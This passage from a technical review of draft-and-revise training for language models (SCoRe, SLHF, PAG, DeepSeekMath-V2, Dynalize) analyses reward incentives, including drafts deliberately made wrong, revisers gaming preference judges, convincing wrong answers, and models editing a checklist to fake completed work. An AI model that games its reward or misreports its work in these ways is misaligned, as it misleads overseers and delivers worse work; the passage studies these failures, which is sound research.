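SCoRe begins by training the model to revise while keeping its drafts much as they were. Let $r_1$ be 1 if the draft is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $r_2$ be the same for the revision. The first stage maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r_2-\beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This strong penalty covers only the draft, so the model can't gain much by drafting better and has to learn to correct the original model's mistakes. A weaker KL penalty, left out of the formula, covers both answers.

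The second stage trains both answers. The draft earns $r_1$, and the revision earns $r_2$ plus a progress bonus of $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, retrained SCoRe on newer models with $\alpha$ set to 10, which gives these rewards:

| Draft | Revision | Draft's reward | Revision's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
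| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus gives the reviser no more incentive to fix a wrong draft than to keep a right one. The revision's reward equals $(1+\alpha)r_2-\alpha r_1$, and the reviser can't change $r_1$, so a right revision earns 11 more than a wrong one whether or not the draft was right. If each answer is trained only on its own reward, the bonus has on average the same effect as multiplying the revision's reward by 11. This resembles the extra weight that SLHF puts on its reviser.

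The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

| Training | First answer | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Imitating corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without its first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

Kumar and colleagues describe this as a 15.6-point gain in self-correction, because revising raised SCoRe's score by 4.4 points and lowered the original model's by 11.2. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a harder comparison. It reached 61.8% with a single answer, and SCoRe's revised answers beat that by 2.6 points, or 13 problems. Removing the first stage lowered SCoRe's score by 3.0 points and removing the bonus lowered it by 1.8, but chance could explain much of either difference.

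Revision helped more in programming. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, revising raised the score of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained with SCoRe from 52.4% to 64.6%, while the original model went from 53.7% to 56.7%. On MATH, revising with SCoRe also beat independent sampling when both had a budget of 32 answers per problem. Voting over independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers and revising each once raised it by 10.5.

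### Trouble with small models

In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that SCoRe's first stage collapsed on Qwen2.5-1.5B. The draft's KL divergence grew uncontrollably and the reward fell to zero.

Cho and colleagues think the cause is that this model's revisions start out as near-copies of its drafts. Of its wrong second answers, 93% differed very little from the draft, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. An update that changes such a revision also changes the draft, so the reward and the penalty conflict. To test this, they first taught the model to write second answers that differed from its drafts. Training then stayed stable, even with a strong penalty.

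Size may not be the whole problem. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, used SCoRe to train the chat version of the same model on mathematics, and training did not collapse. Cho and colleagues started from a version without chat training, which may have been less able to respond to a request for a revision. But SCoRe brought no advantage in *PAG*. It scored 63.9% after revision, while ordinary two-turn training scored 64.0%, even though the model trained that way changed its answers less and less often.

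### When a weak draft pays

A bonus for improvement causes a different problem if the drafter also benefits from it. In SCoRe's reward table, a wrong draft followed by a right revision earns 11 in total, while a right draft that stays right earns 2. Suppose training credits the total to both answers, and the model already knows how to solve the problem. A deliberate mistake then pays if the chance that the reviser will correct it is above

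$$\frac{2}{1+\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=10$, that is 18%. When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, a mistake never increases the expected reward. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value above 1, so it matters a lot which answer gets the credit.

SCoRe adds the bonus only to the revision's reward, and a correct draft still earns a point. According to Cho and colleagues, SCoRe computes each answer's reward independently. If so, the drafter gains nothing from a mistake that the reviser corrects. SCoRe's first training stage also keeps drafts close to the original model's. These safeguards seem to work, since first answers became more accurate when Abbasloo and Cheng retrained SCoRe on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B.

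Tang and colleagues saw what happens without such safeguards. They added a small bonus whenever the revised chart scored higher than the first, and credited it to both versions:

| Reward | First version's score | Revision's score | Charts improved | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision's score | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Revision's score and bonus | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| Both scores and bonus | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
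| Revisions first, then both versions | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |

With the bonus, more than a third of the first drafts didn't run, while the final charts were about as good as before. A developer who tracked only how often revision helped would have seen what looked like a large improvement, from 3.4% to 87.5%. Someone who sees only the final chart loses little, but the model spends half its effort on an unusable draft.

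When the first version was rewarded too, the drafts were good again, but the copying also returned. Tang and colleagues got their best results by dropping that reward and training in two stages. They first trained only the revisions, comparing eight revisions of the same draft so that any difference in reward came from the edits. They then trained both versions on the revision's score. The finished model scored 84.8 after one revision, only 0.5 points more than a model trained to write a single version, which scored 84.3.

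Cho and colleagues ran into the same exploit when they rewarded only the difference $r_2-r_1$. Their own method, CoCoS, uses

$$(r_2-r_1)+\tfrac12 r_1$$

where each $r$ is the share of tests that the code passes. In principle this still favours weak drafts, because a failed draft that the model then fixes earns 1, while a correct draft that stays correct earns only ½. But a mistake pays only if the model will correct it more than half the time, and Qwen2.5-1.5B corrected about a fifth of its wrong drafts. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, CoCoS scored 45.0% with its drafts and 54.2% with its revisions. A stronger model that can fix most of its mistakes might need a different weight.

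SLHF doesn't have this problem, because the drafter loses whatever the reviser gains. Leaving the KL penalties aside, a weak draft that the reviser beats 90% of the time gives the drafter a reward of 0.10, and a strong one it beats 55% of the time gives 0.45. Putting more weight on the reviser doesn't change this, since the draft's update still uses only the drafter's own reward.

### When a misleading draft pays

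Under the zero-sum reward, a drafter can raise its win rate by writing a better answer, but also by writing one that the reviser handles badly. Pásztor and colleagues did not test whether drafters do this, so the concern comes from reasoning about the objective.

Suppose the drafter can write either of two answers. Draft A is clear, and the reviser beats it 60% of the time, so the drafter's reward is 0.40. Draft B is a tangled set of claims that depend on each other. The reviser often breaks something when it edits B, so its revisions win only 45% of the time and the drafter's reward is 0.55. Training therefore favours B, even though readers prefer A to B 70% of the time. The judge is right about every pair it sees, but it never compares A with B. A draft could also mislead the reviser by including a false premise that the reviser builds on, or by ending with an assurance that the answer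 needs no changes.

An ideal reviser can't be misled, because it can always ignore the draft and write the best answer from scratch. The drafter can only mislead a reviser by exploiting its weaknesses, which is another reason to let the reviser learn faster. A reviser that ignores drafts wastes whatever is useful in them, but it is also harder to mislead.

Real models can be argued out of correct answers. Abbasloo and Cheng had Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B answer questions, read an argument against their answer, and answer again. When the first answer was right and the argument supported a wrong one, Qwen ended with the right answer only 53% of the time, and Gemma 25%. The arguments came from language models that nobody had trained to mislead.

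The tests in which half-billion-parameter models revised each other's drafts give indirect but fairly reassuring evidence that the drafter did not learn to mislead the reviser. The judge rated SLHF drafts and Nash answers equally, but only the SLHF drafter had trained against a reviser. If it had learned to mislead, its drafts should have been harder to improve, yet all four revisers did about equally well on both. A more capable drafter, or one trained for longer, could still learn to mislead.

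### How much weight each role should get

Even without perverse incentives, training one role can come at the expense of the other because both share one network. Pásztor and colleagues varied $\kappa$, the weight on the reviser's part of the loss, for the half-billion-parameter model. The table gives win rates against the starting model on validation prompts.

| Reviser's weight | Drafter | Reviser |
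|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 71.0% | 78.3% |

The drafter gets worse as the reviser's weight grows. The reviser does best at a weight of 5, but at 10 its score falls back to its starting level, perhaps because the drafts got worse or because such a large weight makes training unstable. The reviser's scores differ by only about 2 points across weights, so 5 is only a rough guide. A developer who often shows users the first draft might prefer equal weights, although at 1.5 billion parameters equal weights led to short, empty replies that the judge scored highly.

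Another option is to leave the drafter fixed and train only the reviser. When Formenti and colleagues tried this, the reviser met every requirement on 28.3% of IFEval prompts, compared with 35.1% when the drafter was trained too. They suggest that a reviser trained against a fixed drafter can exploit that drafter's habits instead of writing useful answers.

This is weak evidence about SLHF, because both revisers had learned to write answers that several preference models disagree about, rather than answers people would like. The benefit also varied by type of requirement. The reviser with a learning drafter did far better than the other reviser on how an answer starts or ends (58% against 28%), but worse on capital letters (22% against 34%).

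The experiments by Cho and colleagues are closer to normal use, since they rewarded working code. Training only the revisions raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MBPP from 46.4% to 48.6%, while joint training reached 54.2%. With DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, training only the revisions produced a larger gain from draft to revision than joint training did (19 points versus 12), but a lower final score (55.4% versus 60.4%). On two other programming benchmarks, the final scores of the two DeepSeek-Coder versions were within a point of each other.

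### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

Several newer methods reward the model for judging its draft correctly, which encourages it to read the draft without rewarding mistakes. In PAG, by Jiang and colleagues, the model checks its answer and writes a new one only if it finds an error. Each correct answer and each correct check earns one point. PAG also adds a progress bonus like SCoRe's, but rewards from later steps don't count towards earlier ones, so the model gains nothing by planting an error in its draft. PAG kept the second answers from becoming copies of the first, but it improved accuracy only slightly. The 1.5-billion-parameter chat model scored 65.2% after revision, against 64.0% with ordinary two-turn training.

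Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used self-assessment to train a model to write mathematical proofs. When they asked the model to write a proof and evaluate it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore changed the reward to

$$0.76\times\text{proof score}+0.24\times\text{assessment score}$$

The verifier gives each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The model's assessment of its own proof is rewarded for predicting that score and listing only real flaws. A worthless proof that the model calls perfect earns nothing, while the same proof with an honest assessment earns up to 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the model never gains by writing a bad proof in order to criticise it.

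The listed flaws need checking because an earlier version of the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues trained another model to check the flaws and added its verdict to the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by that model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores were no less accurate.

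The trained model can then revise until it gives its own proof full marks. On problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, average scores rose substantially as Shao and colleagues allowed more attempts, up to eight. The scores came from the verifier whose judgements the model had learned to predict, so they probably overstate the quality of its proofs. But in a separate test with far more computation, human experts found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. Self-assessment would be harder to reward for summaries or advice, where people may disagree about what counts as a flaw.

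Abbasloo and Cheng reward judgement differently. Their model answers a question, argues against its own answer in a separate context, then judges that argument and gives a final answer. In their own code, they had seen models spoil the first answer so that there was always something to correct. In the final design, the first and final answers each earn 1 if correct, and a correct judgement of the argument earns 0.4. A correct final answer earns 2 instead of 1 if both the first answer and the argument against it were wrong. A correct first answer that survives a wrong challenge therefore earns 2.4 in total, and a model that starts with a wrong answer can't earn more. The opposing argument earns nothing, so the model has no incentive to make it weak or misleading.

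The reward also includes equal penalties for abandoning a right answer and for refusing a valid correction, but training still made the models less likely to change their answers. Qwen3-8B kept its right answers against wrong challenges 89% of the time, up from 53%, but ended with the right answer after a valid correction only 53% of the time, down from 84%. Its overall accuracy after a challenge still rose from 63.5% to 75.8%, because Qwen was right and its challenger wrong more than twice as often as the reverse. With SCoRe, accuracy was 63.1%. When the challenger was GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, the trained Gemma model scored lower than the untrained one (72.3% versus 76.3%), probably because giving way was usually the right choice.

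## Does the reviser learn to game the judge?

Replacing the scalar reward with a preference model doesn't remove the incentive to game the judge. SLHF trains the reviser to win comparisons, and the preference model that decides them is itself a network fitted to a limited set of judgements. Suppose this model puts the chance that a revision beats the draft at $p+e$, where $p$ is the true share of people who would prefer the revision and $e$ is the model's error. The ideal reviser is then

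$$\omega^*(y'\mid x,y)\;\propto\;\omega_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x,y)\,\exp\big(p(y'\succ y\mid x)/\beta_R\big)\,\exp\big(e(x,y,y')/\beta_R\big)$$

If the judge makes the same error on every revision, the error cancels out when the reviser's probabilities are scaled to add up to one. Similarly, Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that adding a constant to every scalar score doesn't change which answer is best. Errors that differ between revisions do matter. If the judge overrates one revision by a single percentage point, the ideal reviser's odds of writing it rise by about 11% at a penalty of 0.1. At 0.001, the penalty in SLHF's main experiments, they rise about 22,000-fold. Real training stops well short of this ideal but pushes the reviser in the same direction.

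A reviser that sees the draft can win by changing only a detail that the judge overrates, which then decides the comparison. It can also exploit inconsistent verdicts. If a judge mistakenly prefers C to A, B to C and A to B, the reviser can go from A to C to B and back to A, winning every comparison while the text ends up where it started. This can't happen with a scalar judge, because each winning revision must score higher than the text it replaces.

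### Empty replies that win

The clearest case of gaming in SLHF comes from a test of how much weight to give the reviser. Pásztor and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with five different weights and measured each role's win rate against the starting model on validation prompts:

| Reviser's weight | Drafter | Reviser |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 85.1% |
| 2 | 71.9% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 80.3% |
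| 4 | 73.6% | 80.7% |
| 5 | 72.0% | 81.8% |

Equal weights gave the best scores by a clear margin, but the resulting model answered every prompt with a short, polite offer of help that asked the user for more information. Pásztor and colleagues call these replies "qualitatively undesirable". A developer who chose the weight by win rate alone would have picked this model.

The judge's design partly explains this result. The judge takes a vote among five reward models, two of which give higher scores to shorter and simpler answers. A one-line reply almost always wins those two votes, but they are only 40% of the total. To reach 85% overall, the empty replies must also have won on helpfulness, correctness and coherence at least 75% of the time on average. The three reward models that were supposed to measure quality therefore usually scored an offer of help above an actual attempt at an answer.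 The RLHF baseline's canned refusal won on helpfulness only about a third of the time.

The drafter and reviser scored almost the same, so this exploit didn't depend on seeing the draft. Competition between the two roles didn't prevent it, because an empty draft loses only if the reviser can write something the judge scores higher, and this judge apparently scored few replies higher than an empty one. It's hard to say how much the equal weights contributed, since the half-billion-parameter model trained normally with them.

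A better judge may make the reviser less likely to game it. In the 8-billion-parameter experiment, the reviser's gains persisted when GPT-4, which was not used in training, judged the outputs.

### Convincing wrong answers

Gaming is easier to measure when answers are right or wrong. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3 4B answer GSM8K problems and then judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. DPO then trained the model towards answers it had accepted and away from those it had rejected. This setup has no reviser, but it similarly rewards the model for writing whatever the judge will accept.

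After training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, accuracy rose slightly and the judge's acceptance rate wasn't inflated.

The judge didn't simply have a taste for longer text. The wrong answers it accepted after training were shorter on average than before, with a clean layout and bad arithmetic. They also fooled judges that had played no part in training. The table shows how many of the policy's wrong answers each judge accepted:

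| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44% | 55% |

A common test for gaming is to check the results with a different judge. If that judge also prefers the new answers, its preference is good evidence only if it doesn't share the training judge's blind spots. The same doubt applies to GPT-4's preference for SLHF's revisions.

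The size of the effect depends heavily on how often the model is right. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge's acceptance rate then exceeds the true accuracy by

$$(1-a)f-am\;\le\;1-a$$

At 20% accuracy, this gap can be as large as 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured 74. Accuracy was that low only because Zhou made the policy answer in a fixed format without reasoning. When the policy could reason first, it got about 84% right at the start and the gap was only 9 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model already answered well, no gap appeared.

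A capable model therefore has little room to game a judge on problems it can nearly always solve. But preference training is mostly for tasks such as advice and summaries, where nobody can check the answer against a solution, so a reviser may have much more room to game the judge.

### Gaming without training

A model can also game a judge without changing its weights. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of the model scored the essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested changes, and another copy rewrote it. Three people also scored each version, and no person scored two versions from the same series of revisions.

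With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. People agreed with the judge that grammar and punctuation kept improving. But they saw no further gains in depth, detail or style after the first revision, and sometimes saw a decline. The gap between judge and human scores was smaller with GPT-4, and human scores rose again in the later rounds.

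A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time, without the earlier feedback and revisions, gave scores close to the human ones, so the gap depended on what the judge could see. Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer exploited mistaken ideas about good writing that the judge shared because both were the same model. But the fresh copy was also the same model, so shared mistakes can't be the whole explanation. The judge may also have raised its scores because it could see that the writer had followed its advice.

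Showing the judge earlier rounds doesn't by itself explain the gap either. Pan and colleagues varied whether the writer and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds. GPT-3.5's scores clearly drifted from human scores when both saw the same number. When the numbers differed, the gap wasn't statistically significant, even though the judge still saw at least one earlier round. However, 23 essays in each setting may have been too few to detect a moderate effect.

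SLHF's judge is more like the fresh copy, since it is given the prompt and two answers but no record of which model advised the other. The risk of gaming is higher in pipelines where a model writes feedback on its own answer and then scores the revision.

Both of these models are now obsolete, and stronger models don't always game less, despite GPT-4's better result. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI models of that year a task with a checklist, told them their score after each attempt and asked them to reflect before trying again. A model could get a high score only by editing the checklist to make it look as if it had done work that it hadn't. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 single attempts, but did so in 2% of runs with reflection. Other models did so in as many as 97% of runs, and the more capable ones tended to find the trick sooner.

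The two results are compatible. In the essay experiment, one model was both writer and judge, so a stronger model improved both the writing and the judging. In the checklist task, the scoring stayed the same, so a stronger model only got better at exploiting it. The checklist task offered no honest way to succeed, so the 97% isn't an estimate of how often models cheat in ordinary use.

Later evidence suggests that gaming without training isn't limited to these models. In programming and competition mathematics, Zhou found the same rise in convincing wrong answers when the judge only picked the best of several answers. In a deployed system that Wahi describes, an automated process rewrote the prompt to raise a judge's score. One rewrite used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the share of the system's explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system was no more precise at identifying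 defects, which was its job.

Selection has a built-in limit that training lacks. Choosing the best of $n$ answers can move the output probabilities by a KL divergence of at most

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 16 answers, this is about 1.8. Selection therefore mostly picks up faults that a model already produces fairly often, whereas training can make a very rare exploit common. A rewritten prompt has no such limit, since one added sentence can change every answer.

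### Are preference models easier to exploit?

General preference models can represent cycles, but Formenti and colleagues argue that this flexibility may make them easier to exploit. Suppose a prompt has $K$ possible answers and $n$ people vote on each pair. An estimator that makes no assumptions about preferences has to learn each pair from that pair's $n$ votes alone, while a scalar estimator can pool all the comparisons that involve an answer. Formenti and colleagues compare the largest error each estimator could make on any pair, because a policy that optimises against a judge will tend to find the judge's worst mistakes.

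They assume that people's preferences really do follow a single score, so that $p(y_i\succ y_j)=\tfrac12+r_i-r_j$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error is then no more than

$$\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(K(K-1)/\delta\big)}{2n}}}_{\text{each pair separately}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}}}_{\text{one score per answer}}$$

With 20 answers, 100 votes per pair and 95% confidence, the limit is 21 percentage points for separate pairs and 8 points for scores. Apart from slowly changing terms, the ratio of the first limit to the second grows in proportion to $\sqrt K$.

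This compares two guarantees, not actual errors, and assumes that a scalar reward is correct. If preferences form a cycle, a scalar model has an error that no number of votes can remove. In the example with groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, the Bradley–Terry fit is wrong by 17 percentage points on every pair. Once each pair has about 83 votes, counting the votes on each pair separately is guaranteed, with 95% confidence, to give a smaller error.

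A real preference model also has to apply what it learned from some texts to others, instead of learning each pair separately, because almost every pair of possible answers has no votes. It does this with a neural network, as a scalar reward model does. The two kinds of model had nearly identical accuracy when Huang and colleagues trained them on the same data, but average accuracy is a poor guide to their worst errors.

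The SLHF experiments don't settle whether the reviser learns to game the judge. The RLHF baseline collapsed into its canned refusal, while the policies trained on votes among the same five reward models did not, possibly because a vote limits what a policy can gain from an extreme score on one attribute. An answer that is far shorter than its rival gets the same vote for brevity as one that is slightly shorter. But the empty replies at 1.5 billion parameters show that a policy can game a vote too.

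### Using a reviser to find the judge's errors

If optimisation finds a judge's mistakes, a developer could use it to look for them on purpose. Formenti and colleagues do this with a game between a drafter and a reviser. Instead of asking which answer wins, they score each pair by how much five preference models disagree about it:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat p_1(y\succ y'\mid x),\dots,\hat p_5(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

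The reviser is trained to read the draft and write an alternative that makes the five models disagree about which answer is better. The drafter is trained to write answers for which no such alternative exists. KL penalties keep both close to their starting points. The developer can then have someone label the pairs with the most disagreement and use the labeled pairs to improve the judge.

Disagreement is a reasonable signal because the five models learned from different prompts, so their verdicts should be similar where the data are clear and vary where the data are unclear. Formenti and colleagues checked this on about 37,600 new pairs, using verdicts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the language model that also labelled the training data, as the correct answers. The five models' average verdict matched DeepSeek's 92% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the least disagreement, and 59% of the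 time in the tenth with the most. None of these results therefore measure agreement with people.

They then compared pairs of answers from the trained drafter and reviser with pairs from the same models before training. A pair counts as "high disagreement" if its level of disagreement would put it in the top tenth of the untrained models' pairs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
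| Pairs with high disagreement | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Pairs with high disagreement that the judges get wrong | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| All pairs that the judges get wrong | 34.3% | 19.4% |

Training more than doubled the share of pairs that both showed high disagreement and were errors, which is useful if generating text is the main bottleneck. But the bottleneck is usually labelling, and by that measure the game looks worse than no training. About 30% of high-disagreement pairs were errors after training, compared with roughly 44% before. Even a random pair from the untrained models had a 34% chance of being an error.

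Near ties don't explain the difference between the trained and untrained models, though some of the untrained models' errors may be near ties, which matter less. Counting only cases where more than 80% of DeepSeek's repeated verdicts went one way, about a fifth of the trained models' high-disagreement pairs were errors, compared with about a quarter for the untrained models.

The best argument for the game is that a model searching for weaknesses could find those that another model would exploit, whereas a random mistake may never affect training. However, this reviser looked for disagreement rather than undeserved wins. Formenti and colleagues also tried rewarding the reviser for beating the draft according to one of the five judges, which is closer to SLHF, and found about as many high-disagreement pairs.

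Some of the pairs resemble the edits one would worry about in SLHF. In one example, the prompt includes a passage about the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A and asks who founded it. The drafter correctly answers S. Truett Cathy. The reviser gives the same name but adds that the S "likely stands for Stephen". The passage doesn't support this, and the S actually stood for Samuel. A judge that rewards detail could easily prefer the revision.

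Disagreement among the judges can't reveal mistakes they all share. All five models learned from one labeller, so they probably inherited some of its mistakes. Using different model families helps only partly. In Zhou's experiment, even a panel that required all three families to agree accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Training directly against the panel's verdict didn't solve the problem. If every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks plausible, a policy can get the whole panel to accept its errors by making them look more plausible.

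### Penalising exploits as they appear

Formenti and colleagues did not test whether retraining the judges on the errors they found would make the judges harder to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar repair on a scalar reward model, along with an alternative called Dynalize.

Dynalize leaves the reward model alone and adds a changing list of penalties. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent answers along with their scores. It looks for a habit that the reward model seems to favour and describes it in words. A smaller model then checks each new answer for every habit on the list. The training reward is

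$$r_t(x,y)=r_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\sum_j h_j(x,y)$$

where $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A penalty leaves the list once sampled answers stop triggering it.

Baldo and colleagues used this to train Qwen3.5-35B on clinical counselling and creative writing. Each task had its own reward model, fitted to human preferences, and a separate benchmark to measure quality.

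| Task | Training | Best benchmark score | Score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while quality fell. By the end of training, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize did better than training without penalties, at its peak and at the end. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but two other judges found much the same advantage.

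Many of these habits are harmless in a single answer, so a judge that sees only one answer or one pair is unlikely to penalize them. But a person who reads a hundred replies soon notices that most begin the same way. A reviser could become repetitive in the same way if it learns one reliable improvement and applies it to every draft.

Giving the reward model more of the conversation didn't solve this. In one experiment, the counsellor wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each new reply with the earlier ones included in its input. It could therefore have penalized the repetition, but its scores rose and quality fell as before.

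Retraining the reward model didn't stop the gaming either. Baldo and colleagues built about 15,000 new pairs and added them to the original 30,000. Each new pair had a good answer with none of the habits Dynalize had found in counselling, and another answer with at least one. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%), and the policy still gamed it, mostly through different habits.

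That result is discouraging for any plan to find a judge's errors and train them away. The test was incomplete, though, because Baldo and colleagues retrained the judge only once. They also used the old reward model and the list of habits, rather than people, to label the new pairs, so the new model may have inherited some of the old one's mistakes.

Dynalize hasn't been tried on a reviser in these experiments, but the method doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. Drafts might help, because a habit the reviser has learned would show up as a recurring difference between drafts and revisions. The main weakness would still be that the method can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in several answers.

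### Judges that learn from the policy

Retraining can also make a judge worse. Developers often alternate between training the policy and updating the reward model on the policy's latest answers, so that the reward model stays accurate as the policy changes. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study this loop without a reviser. They model it as a Stackelberg game in which the policy leads and the reward model follows, as in STA-RLHF.

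If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the policy produces more answers of that kind, and they then dominate the next round of the reward model's training data. Gauthier and colleagues show that this can reinforce the original error instead of correcting it, a result they call alignment collapse. In their small simulations, it was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted.

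The policy doesn't have to manipulate the reward model for this to happen. The collapse comes from ordinary training, which treats the reward model as fixed and ignores how today's answers will change it. A policy that took this into account would maximise

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)+\big\langle \bar g,\;I(x,y)\big\rangle$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is how the reward model's parameters change when this answer gets slightly more weight in training, and $\bar g$ is the direction of change that would most increase the policy's average reward. If the labels are accurate, retraining on an overrated answer should lower its score, so the extra term discourages the policy from writing it.

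However, foresight isn't automatically safe, because the formula also rewards an answer for raising the scores of the policy's other answers after retraining, whether or not they deserve it. The version that Gauthier and colleagues use in practice avoids this incentive by considering only how an answer's own score changes with the reward model's latest update. If the score falls, the earlier one was probably too high, and the policy gets less credit for the answer.

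The experiment trained Llama 3.2 1B with the new method for 500 rounds. Another language model then compared the trained policy's answers to 817 TruthfulQA questions with those of a policy trained in the standard way. The new method won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, a small advantage. A version that could look up the correct preferences won 440 and lost 256, but a developer who had those preferences would hardly need a reward model.

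SLHF avoids this loop because its preference model stays fixed throughout training. The risk would return if a developer regularly updated the preference model on new drafts and revisions, as Formenti and colleagues propose for their game.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's most effective remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, which could stay in view. This judge accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers. Telling the judge to recompute the solution while it looked at the proposed answer didn't help much, and it still accepted 72%. Using the judge that committed first as the training reward kept the policy from learning to write convincing errors.

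The method works because the judge accepts an answer only if the answer matches the judge's own. To accept a wrong answer, the judge has to make the same mistake independently. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% in Zhou's experiment. The judge had a large advantage there because it could solve most of the problems that the policy got wrong when answering without reasoning. The guarantee would be much weaker for a judge that usually fails on a problem. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) is named for this limitation.

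Most preference judgements have no single correct answer to match, but a judge could still commit to part of its verdict in advance. In the caffeine example, it could read the Reddit post and write down the gummies' brand and price before it sees either summary. It would then be more likely to catch a reviser that invented a price, though it would still have to decide whether the extra details were worth four more words.

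## What does research on debate add?

Debate is for problems that the judge can't reliably solve, where making it answer first doesn't work. As in draft-and-revise training, one model commits to an answer and a second model tries to beat it. In debate, though, the second model criticizes the answer instead of replacing it, so the judge reads an argument about one text instead of comparing two.

Suppose a draft of the caffeine summary says the gummies cost $20 a week, but the Reddit post says $20 a month. A good reviser corrects the price, and may also add the brand and tighten a sentence. The judge then has two fluent summaries, and can find the error if it notices that the prices differ and checks the post. Otherwise it may prefer the revision for naming the brand, or the draft for being shorter. A debater would point out that the post says a month, not a week, which gives the judge one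 claim to check against one line of the post.

Debate has its own drawbacks here. A debater can win with a false accusation if the judge doesn't check it, and the debate doesn't produce a correct summary.

The two games otherwise have nearly the same form. Without KL penalties, the ideal drafter in SLHF solves the first of these problems and the ideal first debater solves the second:

$$\max_{y}\,\min_{y'}\;p(y\succ y'\mid x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{y}\,\min_{c}\;J(x,y,c)$$

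Here $c$ is a criticism and $J$ is the chance that the judge accepts the answer $y$ after reading $c$. A criticism can explain what is wrong with the draft, but a revision that included this explanation would usually be a worse summary.

### The original proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train models on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and each agent learns to win. After training, the model can answer without a debate.

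The main example in "AI Safety via Debate" begins much like a draft and a revision. Asked where someone should go on vacation, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. If the judge could rank any two destinations correctly, the game could stop there, since Alice, who answers first, could win only by naming the best destination. But the judge may not know that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Alice points this out, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. These later turns let the judge correct comparisons they would otherwise get wrong.

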